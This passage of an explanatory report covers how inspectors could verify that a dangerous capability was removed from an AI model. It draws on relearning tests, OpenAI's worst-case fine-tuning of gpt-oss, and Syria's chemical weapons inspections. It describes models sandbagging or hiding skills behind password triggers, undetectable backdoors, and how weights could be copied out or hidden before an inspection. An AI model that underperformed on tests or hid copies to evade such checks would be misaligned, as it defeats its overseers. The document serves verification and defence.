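About 78% of the knowledge has returned, although the altered model seemed to know almost none of it before fine-tuning. The verifier also takes a comparison model that was never trained on this knowledge and fine-tunes it on the same 800 questions. It scores 29% on the other 200, which is (29 − 25) / 45, or about 9% on the same measure. That small gain could come from chance or from facts that were not completely independent.

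Because the test had only 200 questions, the 60% score has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the share recovered could be from 63% to 93%. The comparison model's 29% has a margin of about 6 points, so that model may have learned nothing useful. The gap between the two models' scores is far too large to be due to chance.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 with four sets of facts: the years of historical events, general knowledge from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays. They trained the altered model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157, then repeated this with a different split. They tried three removal methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers.

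For facts Llama 3 learned in its original training, the altered models regained at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that it wrecked the model's other knowledge, fine-tuning restored much of the accuracy.

The 88% is a ratio of raw scores, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a model that guessed every answer would show a "recovery" of 36%. A model with 88% of the original's score would score about 62%, which is 81% of the original's margin over guessing. The adjustment doesn't change the conclusion, but a verifier should report the adjusted figure.

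### A correction that made the test more credible

The invented birthdays behaved differently. Llama 3 could not have known them, so Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning, then tried to remove them. In their early results, this information came back too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that their list gave some people more than one birthday, so they fixed the list and reran the experiment.

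This time, most of the birthdays did not return after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The models recovered less than 35% of their original accuracy, so they scored below 35%, compared with 31.2% for a model that had never seen the birthdays and got the same fine-tuning. Those two methods seem to have removed the information, but it still came back after RMU.

The correction makes the test more credible, because a test that always found hidden knowledge would be useless. It also weakens the evidence from many other experiments, in which researchers teach a model invented facts and then show that a method can remove them. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning are stored more shallowly and are easier to erase than facts learned in the main training. They had only one such set of facts, so this is not established. But a developer who demonstrates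 its method on freshly taught facts has not shown that it would work on what the model learned from millions of documents.

They also checked that the test could find knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, froze those layers, and trained the second half to suppress the answers, so the facts were certainly still in the network. This training reduced accuracy on the birthdays from 98% to 35%, and the test raised it to 83%.

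The test can still miss facts if a developer hid each one separately, in a different part of the network, because exposing 800 of them might not expose the other 200. It also works only for facts. A model trained to find flaws in 800 programs will get better at finding them in the next 200, so a higher score on those 200 wouldn't show that the model had the skill before training. For skills, a verifier has to rely on *R* and the comparison model, which is difficult to obtain.

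### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

A developer can go further and train its model to be as dangerous as possible before anyone else does. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss before publishing the model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

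Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general ability held up. The published version had scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the full biology training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, so it would have been wrong to treat the published version's refusals as ignorance.

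For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and answers. The resulting model did slightly better than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on one of the company's four tests and worse on the other three. The two models were about equal on average across four more tests that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold, and this comparison contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

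Training on 264 hacking exercises made little difference to the model's cybersecurity scores. It still could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly and giving up too early. Findings like this go out of date quickly, because better tools around the same model could fix some of those failures.

The test measured how dangerous the model could become, not whether a removal had worked. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology material. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, so the reduction apparently made little difference. Wallace and colleagues did not try putting the filtered documents back, though they acknowledge that this might have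 produced further gains. A verifier checking a claim of removal would want that experiment most.

OpenAI lists other reasons why its tests may have underestimated the worst case. Its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it had no examples of previously unknown software flaws. It also did not give competing models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look worse than its rivals. OpenAI chose the tests, ran most of them and judged the results. Even so, few developers have published a test in which they tried so hard to get a bad result.

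### Why sampling works for shells but not for prompts

Checking 294 of the 10,000 shells at random gave a 95% chance of exposing a 1% swap. A few hundred random questions don't give the same assurance about a model, because the calculation assumes that the checks are a random sample of the places where something could be hidden. Concealed behaviour is not spread at random over a model's possible inputs. It may appear only in response to one phrase, one format or one kind of task, and someone who wanted to hide it would choose an input that testers are unlikely to try.

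Testers can't try every possible input to a model. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more possible 20-token texts than particles in the known universe. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a hidden skill appears only after one particular sequence of four. There are 10²⁰ four-token sequences, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need over 3,000 years to try them all. Testers with access to the weights can search more cleverly, but they can't be sure of finding a hidden skill.

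Asking more questions of the same kind adds little evidence that a capability is gone, because a model that has learned to fail multiple-choice biology questions will fail the additional ones for the same reason.

A model's answers may also depend on whether the input looks like a test, whereas a shell can't react to being sampled. A model may deliberately score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Che and colleagues cite research on sandbagging and on "password-locked" models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. A capable model may also recognise a test without being trained to do so.

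Relearning tests are harder to defeat than questions, because fine-tuning a model on correct answers pushes it towards giving them, whatever caused it to fail. Testers should also be suspicious of a score far below guessing. On 100 four-option questions, fewer than one in a thousand guessers would get ten or fewer right, so a model that scores this low is probably recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. Some tests should look like the model's ordinary work for customers. If the model performs very differently on those tests and the formal ones, testers need to find out why before they accept either result.

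Testing also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide behaviour in it that no feasible number of queries will reveal. For certain training algorithms, even inspecting the full weights and training data won't reveal it. The proof doesn't rule out removing hidden behaviour without finding it, which is the subject of later work cited in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). A verifier can also supervise the training. The method that hides behaviour even when the weights are visible relies on tampering with the random numbers used in training, so it fails if the verifier controls those numbers as well as the data and the algorithm.

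### A minimum set of tests

The parties should agree in advance on the subject, the pass mark and how much training the testers may use. The developer should not see the test questions. The testers should run every test on a model in which they have deliberately hidden some knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did, to confirm that their methods can find it. They should report each score with the same model's score on ordinary tasks, so that nobody mistakes general damage to the model for removal of the dangerous capability.

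| Test | Minimum version | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Dangerous subject, safe neighbouring subjects and general skills, with both multiple-choice and free answers | Prompts, plus the original model or its recorded scores |
| Rewording and hostile prompts | The same facts in at least four formats, and several kinds of attack that the developer has not seen | Prompts; the weights for automated searches |
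| Internal examination | Probes, and changes to the activations while the model runs | The weights, or a system that lets testers read and alter activations |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Several harmless datasets, in small and large amounts | Permission to fine-tune |
| Held-out facts | Fine-tune on 80% of a set of independent facts and test on the rest | Permission to fine-tune, and a never-trained comparison model |
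| Relearning cost | Several training methods, with *R* based on the cheapest | The same, with enough computing time to reach the target score on both models |
| Worst-case training | Tools, specialist data and a budget that matches the attacker the parties fear | The weights, large computing resources and experts in the subject |

Outsiders with ordinary customer accounts can run only the fixed questions and the prompt attacks that don't need the weights. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, outsiders can also attempt the relearning tests, but they depend on the developer to train the right model, on the data they sent, for as long as they asked.

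## Searching for what was never declared

Testers can only examine a model they have, just as inspectors can only sample shells they can reach. If the owner leaves something off its declaration, inspectors first have to find it. In Syria, inspectors doubted the declaration for more than ten years but found the missing weapons only after the government that wrote it had fallen.

### A declaration that never added up

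Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, less than a month after sarin-filled rockets killed some 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, it joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid American-led airstrikes. Shipping out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and destroying them and the 27 declared production facilities under inspection, was a considerable achievement during a civil war.

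Checking the declaration went much worse. Starting in 2014, the inspectors raised 26 issues with it, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The OPCW said the other 19 involved "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified chemical warfare agents" and munitions.

Some early doubts came from samples. In May 2015 diplomats told Reuters that inspectors had found undeclared traces of sarin and VX at a Syrian military research site. Other doubts came from gaps and contradictions in Syria's submissions.

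The strongest evidence came from attacks. OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the declared stockpile had left the country. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again. Either way, its declaration was no longer complete. But inspectors couldn't work out from a bomb crater where the bomb had been stored.

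In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare everything it still had, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. The suspension penalized Syria but did not get inspectors into any hidden site.

### What opened the sites

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) refers to "11 years of obstruction by the former regime". By July 2025, OPCW teams had visited nine sites, and the Director-General expected the full list to exceed a hundred, compared with the 26 Syria had originally declared.

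The change of government gave the inspectors several kinds of evidence. They interviewed former weapons experts in August 2025 and again in February 2026. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the interviews further supported its earlier conclusion that the old government had not declared its whole programme. Inspectors also collected over 6,000 documents at the sites they visited. In January 2026 the authorities handed over another 34 sealed boxes, and by June Syria's UN ambassador put the total at more than 60,000 pages, according to Arms Control Today.

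Samples also became more useful because inspectors could return to take more. After finding a warfare agent in the buried barrels in August 2025, they returned in January 2026, took four more samples, and found a second agent.

Even with a cooperative government, evidence disappeared. In August 2025 the experts told inspectors about a site near Aleppo with 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons, along with large storage containers for precursors. Planning a safe visit took until 27 January 2026. When the team arrived, the cylinders were gone and over a dozen of the containers had been emptied. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw pieces that, according to the OPCW, "may have been part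 of gas cylinders". The army opened an investigation.

This may have been ordinary looting or carelessness, since Syria had plenty of scrap metal and too few guards. But it left the inspectors to judge the destruction from fragments, as in Iraq. Israel created more gaps in the record when it bombed sites linked to the old programme after Assad fell, because an airstrike may destroy a weapon but also destroys much of the evidence of what was there.

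The inspectors left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, and returned in April. At the start of May they began visiting high-priority undeclared sites near the northern coast and in the centre of the country. They found dozens of bombs and rockets there, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta.

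Interviews, documents and samples all contributed, but the change of government made most of them possible. Under Assad, an expert who described a secret site to inspectors would have risked his life, and inspectors needed the army's permission to reach the sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* quotes a British diplomat who credited the May finds to Syria's operational support for the team.

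### What remains open in Syria

In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add one production facility, two storage facilities, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. An OPCW team returned in August, checked the stored items against the new declaration, and verified what a UN official called "the irreversible destruction of 42 aerial bombs", according to ThePrint. It was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical weapons.

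The bombs belonged to category three, which covers unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemicals. Crushing them removed a means of delivery but no chemical agent. At the Security Council's meeting on 3 September, several delegations noted that the 19 issues were still unresolved, according to the United Nations' record, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

As late as early November, inspectors identified what they believed was equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference of member states (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). At the same conference, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). It is unclear whether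 this was a separate weapon or one of the items destroyed in August.

By May the inspectors had visited more than 20 sites, but over 100 beyond the original 26 were under suspicion. Finding nothing at one of them is little evidence about the others. In late May Syria had not yet completed any of the three measures demanded in 2020, but the member states had agreed to take its progress into account. They restored its voting rights in July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. The decision rewarded Syria's cooperation and did not certify its declaration as complete.

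Russia, Assad's former ally, disputes part of this history. The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising the case and dragging it out for more than a decade. He also told the Council that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war, that Islamic State had used chemical weapons, and that the OPCW had not shown verifiable evidence for blaming the old government.

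The point about armed groups is fair for a cylinder found in a field, and it is a good reason to publish more of the evidence. It is much less convincing for aerial bombs, because these groups had no air force to drop them. It also has no bearing on whether Syria's declaration was complete, since the former experts themselves described a larger programme than Syria had declared.

The new government has arrested 18 former officials linked to the programme, according to Rudaw, and is preparing the first trial for using the weapons. Trials may bring out new testimony, but they also give others who know about hidden sites a reason to keep quiet. Offering leniency to anyone who reveals an undeclared site would help the search, though victims may reasonably object.

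### A challenge inspection by the clock

The Convention addresses this problem with challenge inspections, in which one member state asks the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty.

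Part X of the treaty's verification annex sets the timetable. The inspected state must learn which site is involved at least 12 hours before the team lands at an agreed point of entry, usually an airport. If it gets only that minimum notice and uses every delay the treaty allows, the inspection goes as follows:

| Hours since the state learned which site | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | The team arrives at the point of entry |
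| 24 | The state must have begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 36 | The first talks about the site's boundary end |
| 48 | The team must have reached the site, where it can watch the exits itself |
| 120 | The state must have given access inside the boundary |

The state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country at the latest. They then have up to 84 hours inside unless the state agrees to more.

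The boundary determines which buildings the team can ask to enter and which exits it can watch. The requesting state draws one on a map. If the inspected state objects, it has to propose another that includes the whole original area, so it can't use the talks to exclude a building it doesn't want inspected. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's boundary applies. The inspectors and the inspected state then negotiate what the team may see inside, a process called managed access that lets the state conceal secrets unrelated to the inspection.

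Exit monitoring is meant to stop the state from removing evidence during these delays. Inspectors can photograph traffic, keep a log and check vehicles as they leave, but they may not search people or their private cars. This exemption made sense for chemical weapons because a production line is too big to fit in a car.

The timetable suits chemical weapons reasonably well, even though five days is a long time. The owner would need trucks to move a large stock of shells, and the accusing state can watch the roads by satellite from the moment it makes the request. A production plant is even harder to move, and scrubbing it may still leave traces of the chemicals in the drains, soil and pipes.

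### Why no state has asked for one

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's 29 years. The usual explanations are the political repercussions, the fear of an inconclusive result, and the availability of other options.

A government that makes a request is formally saying that another may be breaking the treaty, and it may face a request in return. It also has to name the site, which can reveal a spy or show what its satellites can see. If the Council later decides that the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay. The confrontation can also go badly. In 1993, the nuclear inspectorate demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and within weeks announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

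An empty search can also harm the accuser's case. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a site holds weapons, and an inspection starting five days after the warning has a 50% chance of finding any weapons that are there. Finding nothing should lower the government's confidence only to about 82%, by the formula for empty searches. But the accused state would announce that international inspectors had cleared the site, and many people would believe it.

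It is hard to explain by political consequences alone why members didn't use the formal procedure in Syria, because many governments had already publicly accused it of using chemical weapons. The fact that members had other ways to investigate explains more. In September 2013 the Executive Council had already told the OPCW's staff to inspect any other site that a member state identified as part of the programme, unless the OPCW's head thought this unwarranted. Members could therefore ask for a visit without starting the formal procedure. The OPCW also had separate teams to question Syria's declaration and investigate attacks.

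Those routes failed because Syria controlled the roads, the visas and the witnesses, and it would have controlled them during a challenge inspection too. Refusing an inspection would have been a clear breach, but Syria was already in clear breach after missing the 90-day deadline, and Russia could veto any Security Council response. A challenge inspection also needs a particular site, and the attacks showed that weapons existed but not where they were kept.

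The procedure did not deter Syria, which kept undeclared weapons even though it could have faced a request at any time after October 2013. It may have deterred other states, and supporters could argue that a good deterrent is rarely used, but nobody can count the states that decided against cheating because of it. The procedure also gets harder to use each year it goes untested, because a first request would now attract so much attention.

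An AI agreement could avoid some of this by making short-notice visits routine. If an inspectorate chose sites itself, partly at random, no government would have to make an accusation, and finding nothing would not embarrass anyone. The nuclear inspectorate already has a milder power of this kind. In states that have accepted its strengthened rules, it can usually visit a suspect part of a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already there.

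### The same clock applied to a model

Suppose an AI agreement copied the Convention's timetable, and a developer had an undeclared model with one trillion parameters, another word for weights. If each takes up two bytes, the file is two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. There are eight bits in a byte, so the time needed to send it over a line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second is:

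(1,000,000,000,000 × 2 × 8) / 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A developer given 12 hours' notice could send out the model 27 times over a 10-gigabit-per-second line before the inspectors landed. A 100-gigabit line, which is ordinary for a large data centre, could send one copy in under three minutes. By the deadline for access, 120 hours after the notice, even a 37-megabit line, slower than many home connections, could have sent a full copy.

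The developer can take a copy off site without a network. A 2-terabyte disk fits in a pocket, and under the Convention's rules the inspectors could not search the employee carrying it or her car. The developer can then overwrite the original. Inspectors may find residue to sample in an emptied chemical container, as they hoped to near Aleppo, but they can learn nothing from a properly overwritten disk about what it used to hold.

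Shortening the notice would help only a little. If inspectors arrived unannounced and unplugged the building within ten minutes, a copy on the slower line would be incomplete, but one on the faster line would already be finished, so the controls have to be in place before anyone suspects anything.

One possible control is a permanent limit on how fast data can leave the building, enforced by equipment that inspectors have checked. At 10 megabits a second, the model would take 18 and a half days to get out, yet the data centre could still send customers some 300,000 tokens of text a second, assuming four bytes per token. A busy service would need a higher limit, and at 100 megabits a second the whole model could leave in under two days. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut these times by three quarters. The limit would slow secret copying and make it easier to notice if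 somebody is watching the traffic, but it would not stop anyone from carrying the model out on disks.

### What inspectors could still find

Even if the weights are gone, a late inspection of an AI site can find plenty of evidence, and hardware is the easiest to find. A run of 10 million chip-hours that lasts 100 days needs about 4,200 chips, along with their racks, cables and cooling. The owner would need a stream of trucks to remove all that in five days. An undeclared building with that many chips would probably be a violation, whatever was on the disks.

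Inspectors who arrived while the chips were running could require the operator to explain the jobs without stopping or changing them. They could compare what the machines were doing with the declared work, or rerun a sample of that work. If every chip was idle and every disk freshly overwritten, the operator would have to explain that too. Companies also wipe disks for ordinary reasons, so the timing would matter more than the wiping.

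Inspectors should look for logs next. A data centre typically records who logged in, which files they read, which jobs ran and how much data left. An owner can edit its own logs in five days, so inspectors should first request records that it can't easily edit from its electricity supplier, its internet provider and the cloud company that received a 2-terabyte file.

Staff may be the best source on where a copy went. Inspectors could interview engineers separately, before managers had time to rehearse an account with them, and check their answers against each other and against outside records. In Syria, the former experts led inspectors to cylinders that no satellite would have identified. But the government had already lost its power over those experts. An AI company's engineers would still work for the company during the interviews, so they would need legal protection and probably the offer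 of another income.

A challenge inspection could therefore establish that somebody had run a large undeclared model at a site, and perhaps that a file of the right size had left on a certain night, but it could very rarely establish that no copy remained.

### Finding undeclared data centres and chips

In a 2025 study of international AI agreements, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. The first is security features built into AI chips, the next two are separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the last three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat has to defeat every layer to avoid being caught. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time.

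The study covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, and much of the technology it describes still has to be built or tested against attacks. The first three layers also work only on chips that have the features or devices those layers rely on. A cheat would try to obtain chips without them, so inspectors need other ways to find an undeclared data centre.

Large data centres are difficult to hide. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 4,200 chips in the example need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,000 American homes. The largest training sites use at least a hundred times as much. Satellites can photograph their substations, rows of cooling equipment and months of construction, and electricity companies and equipment suppliers have records of them. But the images don't show what the chips are computing, and a 6-megawatt site could pass for a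 small factory or an ordinary commercial data centre. A developer could also spread the training over several such sites, though this would slow it down.

Inspectors can also approach this problem by tracking the supply of chips. A handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so an inspectorate could start from the makers' totals, as UN inspectors did with the serial numbers of Iraq's imported Scud missiles. Suppose the makers have shipped a million chips, and inspectors can find 970,000 in declared data centres and confirm that owners have scrapped another 10,000. The missing 20,000 would be enough for nearly five of the example's training runs at once. This accounting can give useful warning of a large secret project, but it is weakest for chips that owners sold or smuggled before the counting began.

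Like the balance of chip time, chip accounting can miss small jobs. One server with eight chips could teach a model the weapons chemistry skill in the earlier example in three weeks. Running the stolen or hidden trillion-parameter model doesn't take much hardware either. At full size it needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed to a quarter of that size, it would fit on a single eight-chip server, which would draw about as much power as a few electric heaters. An inspectorate that lost track of only one chip in 100,000 would miss ten of the million, enough for one such server.

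### Finding a stored copy

A copy that nobody runs needs no chips and almost no electricity, and a disk in a drawer gives off no heat that a satellite could detect. The three layers of the six-layer scheme that monitor chips have almost no chance of finding such a copy. They might record the copying itself, but only if they were already in place and the file passed through a monitored machine.

| Method | Large undeclared training run | Hidden copy running on one server | Copy stored on a disk |
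|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Good for very large sites, weaker for small or scattered ones | Almost none | None |
| Chip accounting | Good if the makers' totals are reliable | Very weak | None |
| Security features and monitors on chips | Potentially good on chips that have them | Only if the server's chips have them | None, unless they recorded the copying |
| Storage and network logs | Useful where logging was already in place | Weak, but may show the file leaving | The same |
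| Short-notice inspection | Good if inspectors know the site | Possible with a precise tip | Possible with a precise tip |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Good, because many people know | Depends on one or two people | Depends on one or two people |

The main hope of finding a stored copy is therefore that someone who knows about it will report it, which becomes more likely as more people know. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, as they might in a secret training project, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will report it. If three people know about a disk, the chance is about 14%. In practice it would be lower, because whoever hides a disk can choose the three people they trust most.

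An agreement can raise those odds a little with rewards, protection from dismissal and prosecution, and a way to report directly to the inspectorate. It can also make disclosure less risky for companies. Staff may come across forgotten copies years later, and a company that faces ruinous penalties for admitting this has a reason to delete them quietly. Inspectors would then have to reconstruct another destruction they did not witness. Member states set a better example when they restored Syria's vote while it was still amending its declaration, because finding another weapon would then not automatically count against the government that reported it.

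A hidden copy is easier to detect when its owner uses it for more than occasional answers. Serving thousands of users, running large teams of AI agents or training a successor takes many chips, which the other methods can find. If the owner sells access, testers can also compare the copy's answers with saved answers from the supposedly deleted model. But one server may be enough for a capability that does its damage in a single use, such as advice on making a nerve agent.

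## Giving inspectors access without exposing secrets

Even when inspectors reach the right building, its owner may have good reasons to keep parts of it closed. A chemical company has processes its competitors would like to copy, a military base has secret equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and an AI developer has model weights that a thief could use immediately. Inspectors can't tell from a refusal whether the owner is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a violation.

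### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention balances access and secrecy through managed access, the negotiation over what inspectors may see during a challenge inspection. Paragraphs 38 to 50 of its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* set the rules. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitution permits. It may protect national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a breach of the treaty.

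The host can remove sensitive papers from offices and cover equipment. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. Suppose a company makes a medicine with a secret catalyst. The inspectors' instrument would report a nerve agent if it found one, and otherwise only that it had found nothing on the list, so they would learn nothing about the catalyst. However, this kind of analysis can miss weapons that aren't on the list. Member states did not add the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

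If a site has many sensitive rooms, the host can ask the inspectors to choose a set number to enter. If they can choose 10 of 40 rooms, they have a 25% chance of picking the only room that holds evidence. If four rooms hold evidence, they have a 70% chance of picking at least one. A production line that spreads over several rooms is therefore much harder to hide from the inspectors than a single filing cabinet.

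A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive method that will work, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Paragraph 48(d) permits the host to log off its computer systems, which would ruin an AI inspection. Logging off hides little at a chemical plant, because inspectors can still sample the reactors, drains and storage tanks, but at an AI developer's site it would leave them only racks and cables to examine. An AI agreement could let the host restrict what appears on a screen, but it would have to require the host to keep the systems running, preserve the logs and make the models available for testing.

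Limiting what inspectors can search transfers better. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a similar limit for inspections of military drones. Inspectors would examine only the software that controls regulated functions, such as the use of force, and confirm that no AI can command it. The rest of the drone's software would stay hidden from them.

### The nuclear information barrier

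Before a state dismantles a nuclear warhead, inspectors want to confirm that it is real by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria inside a sealed box, and shows only a green or red light.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002. It was meant to check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. They demonstrated prototypes but never used them in an inspection.

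Both the host and the inspector have to trust the measuring box. The host worries that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector worries that it contains a hidden switch that turns the light green for any object. The inspector can't take the box home afterwards to check it, because it has measured a secret object.

One remedy is to build 20 identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement, and the two sides take the others apart. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 5% chance that the inspector picks it. The method assumes that taking a box apart would reveal tampering, which is doubtful for a modern chip with billions of transistors. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s, which is simple enough to examine thoroughly.

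Even a single yes-or-no light can reveal a secret if inspectors are allowed to keep changing the criteria. They could ask whether the mass is above one threshold, then another, halving the range of possible values each time. Twenty answers would narrow that range to about a millionth of its original width. The parties therefore have to agree on the criteria and the number of measurements in advance.

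### What a test of an AI model would expose

The strongest tests for a removed capability require access to the weights, permission to fine-tune them, and the training records. The weights and records are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and they are vulnerable in different ways. An inspector can't memorise two terabytes of weights, but she could remember the main points of how a developer mixes its training data.

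Inspectors also have secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace*, notes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. A developer that saw the questions could also train its model to pass the test.

If a relearning test brings the capability back, the testers have made a dangerous model. They then have to erase it and account for its copies.

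### Working on the developer's premises

In the simplest arrangement, inspectors work in the developer's offices on its computers. They check the hash of the model against the declaration, choose the tests, watch the fine-tuning and leave with notes that the developer has reviewed.

Outside evaluators already get this kind of access for other assessments. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for the eleven weeks to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on how quickly the company's models were improving. This took about 27 weeks of one person's work, and a relearning test on one capability might take less.

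Inspectors on site can also see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before a model's release come too late to catch problems that arise during development. To check a claim that a capability has been removed, on-site inspectors could also test the versions saved during training.

The main weakness is that the developer controls the computers, so it could show inspectors the right hash while loading different weights. Outsiders who learn secrets also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake. It believes they got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. Company laptops reduce this risk by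 keeping the files on the developer's own systems, but they make inspectors more dependent on the developer.

### Running the test on protected hardware

Confidential computing is the closest AI equivalent of an information barrier. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A relearning test could work like this:

1. Both sides read the test program and agree exactly what it may release.
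2. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running, so that either side would notice a substitution.
3. The developer sends in the weights, and the inspectors send in their questions and training texts. Both encrypt their files so that only the protected program can open them.
4. The program tests the model, fine-tunes it and tests it again.
5. It releases the agreed result, along with a short string, like a hash, that ties the result to those particular weights. It then erases everything else, including the retrained model.

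The inspectors can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. Harack describes a demonstration by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, in which the parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. He thinks they could use this approach at scale today, since recent Nvidia chips support it. The computing would be cheap. The comparison model in the earlier example needed 4,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. Most of the expense would come from checking the program and setting up a protected cluster, because a large model needs many chips and all of them have to be secure.

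Harack doubts that current technology would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Baker and colleagues see severe security problems with features built into chips, including suppliers that one side may not trust. They warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. A developer trying to fool the test would also have the chips in its own building, where it could open and probe them at leisure.

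One way to reduce the risk is to put the chips in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Harack proposes this, though he expects a complete system to need a few more years of research and engineering. Each side could also bring its own computer into a sealed room, run the same test on both, and accept the result only if the outputs match, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. But the developer's weights would then be on the inspectors' computer, so it could never leave the room intact.

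### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A developer could pass every test with the altered model and keep selling the original. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that could expose this. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer can then attach to any answer a proof that the committed model produced it.

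If the protected test released the same commitment with its result, inspectors could link the tested model to the one serving customers. They would pose as customers, collect answers and only afterwards choose at random which ones the developer has to prove came from the committed model. If the developer proves 300 of them, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the answers came from another model.

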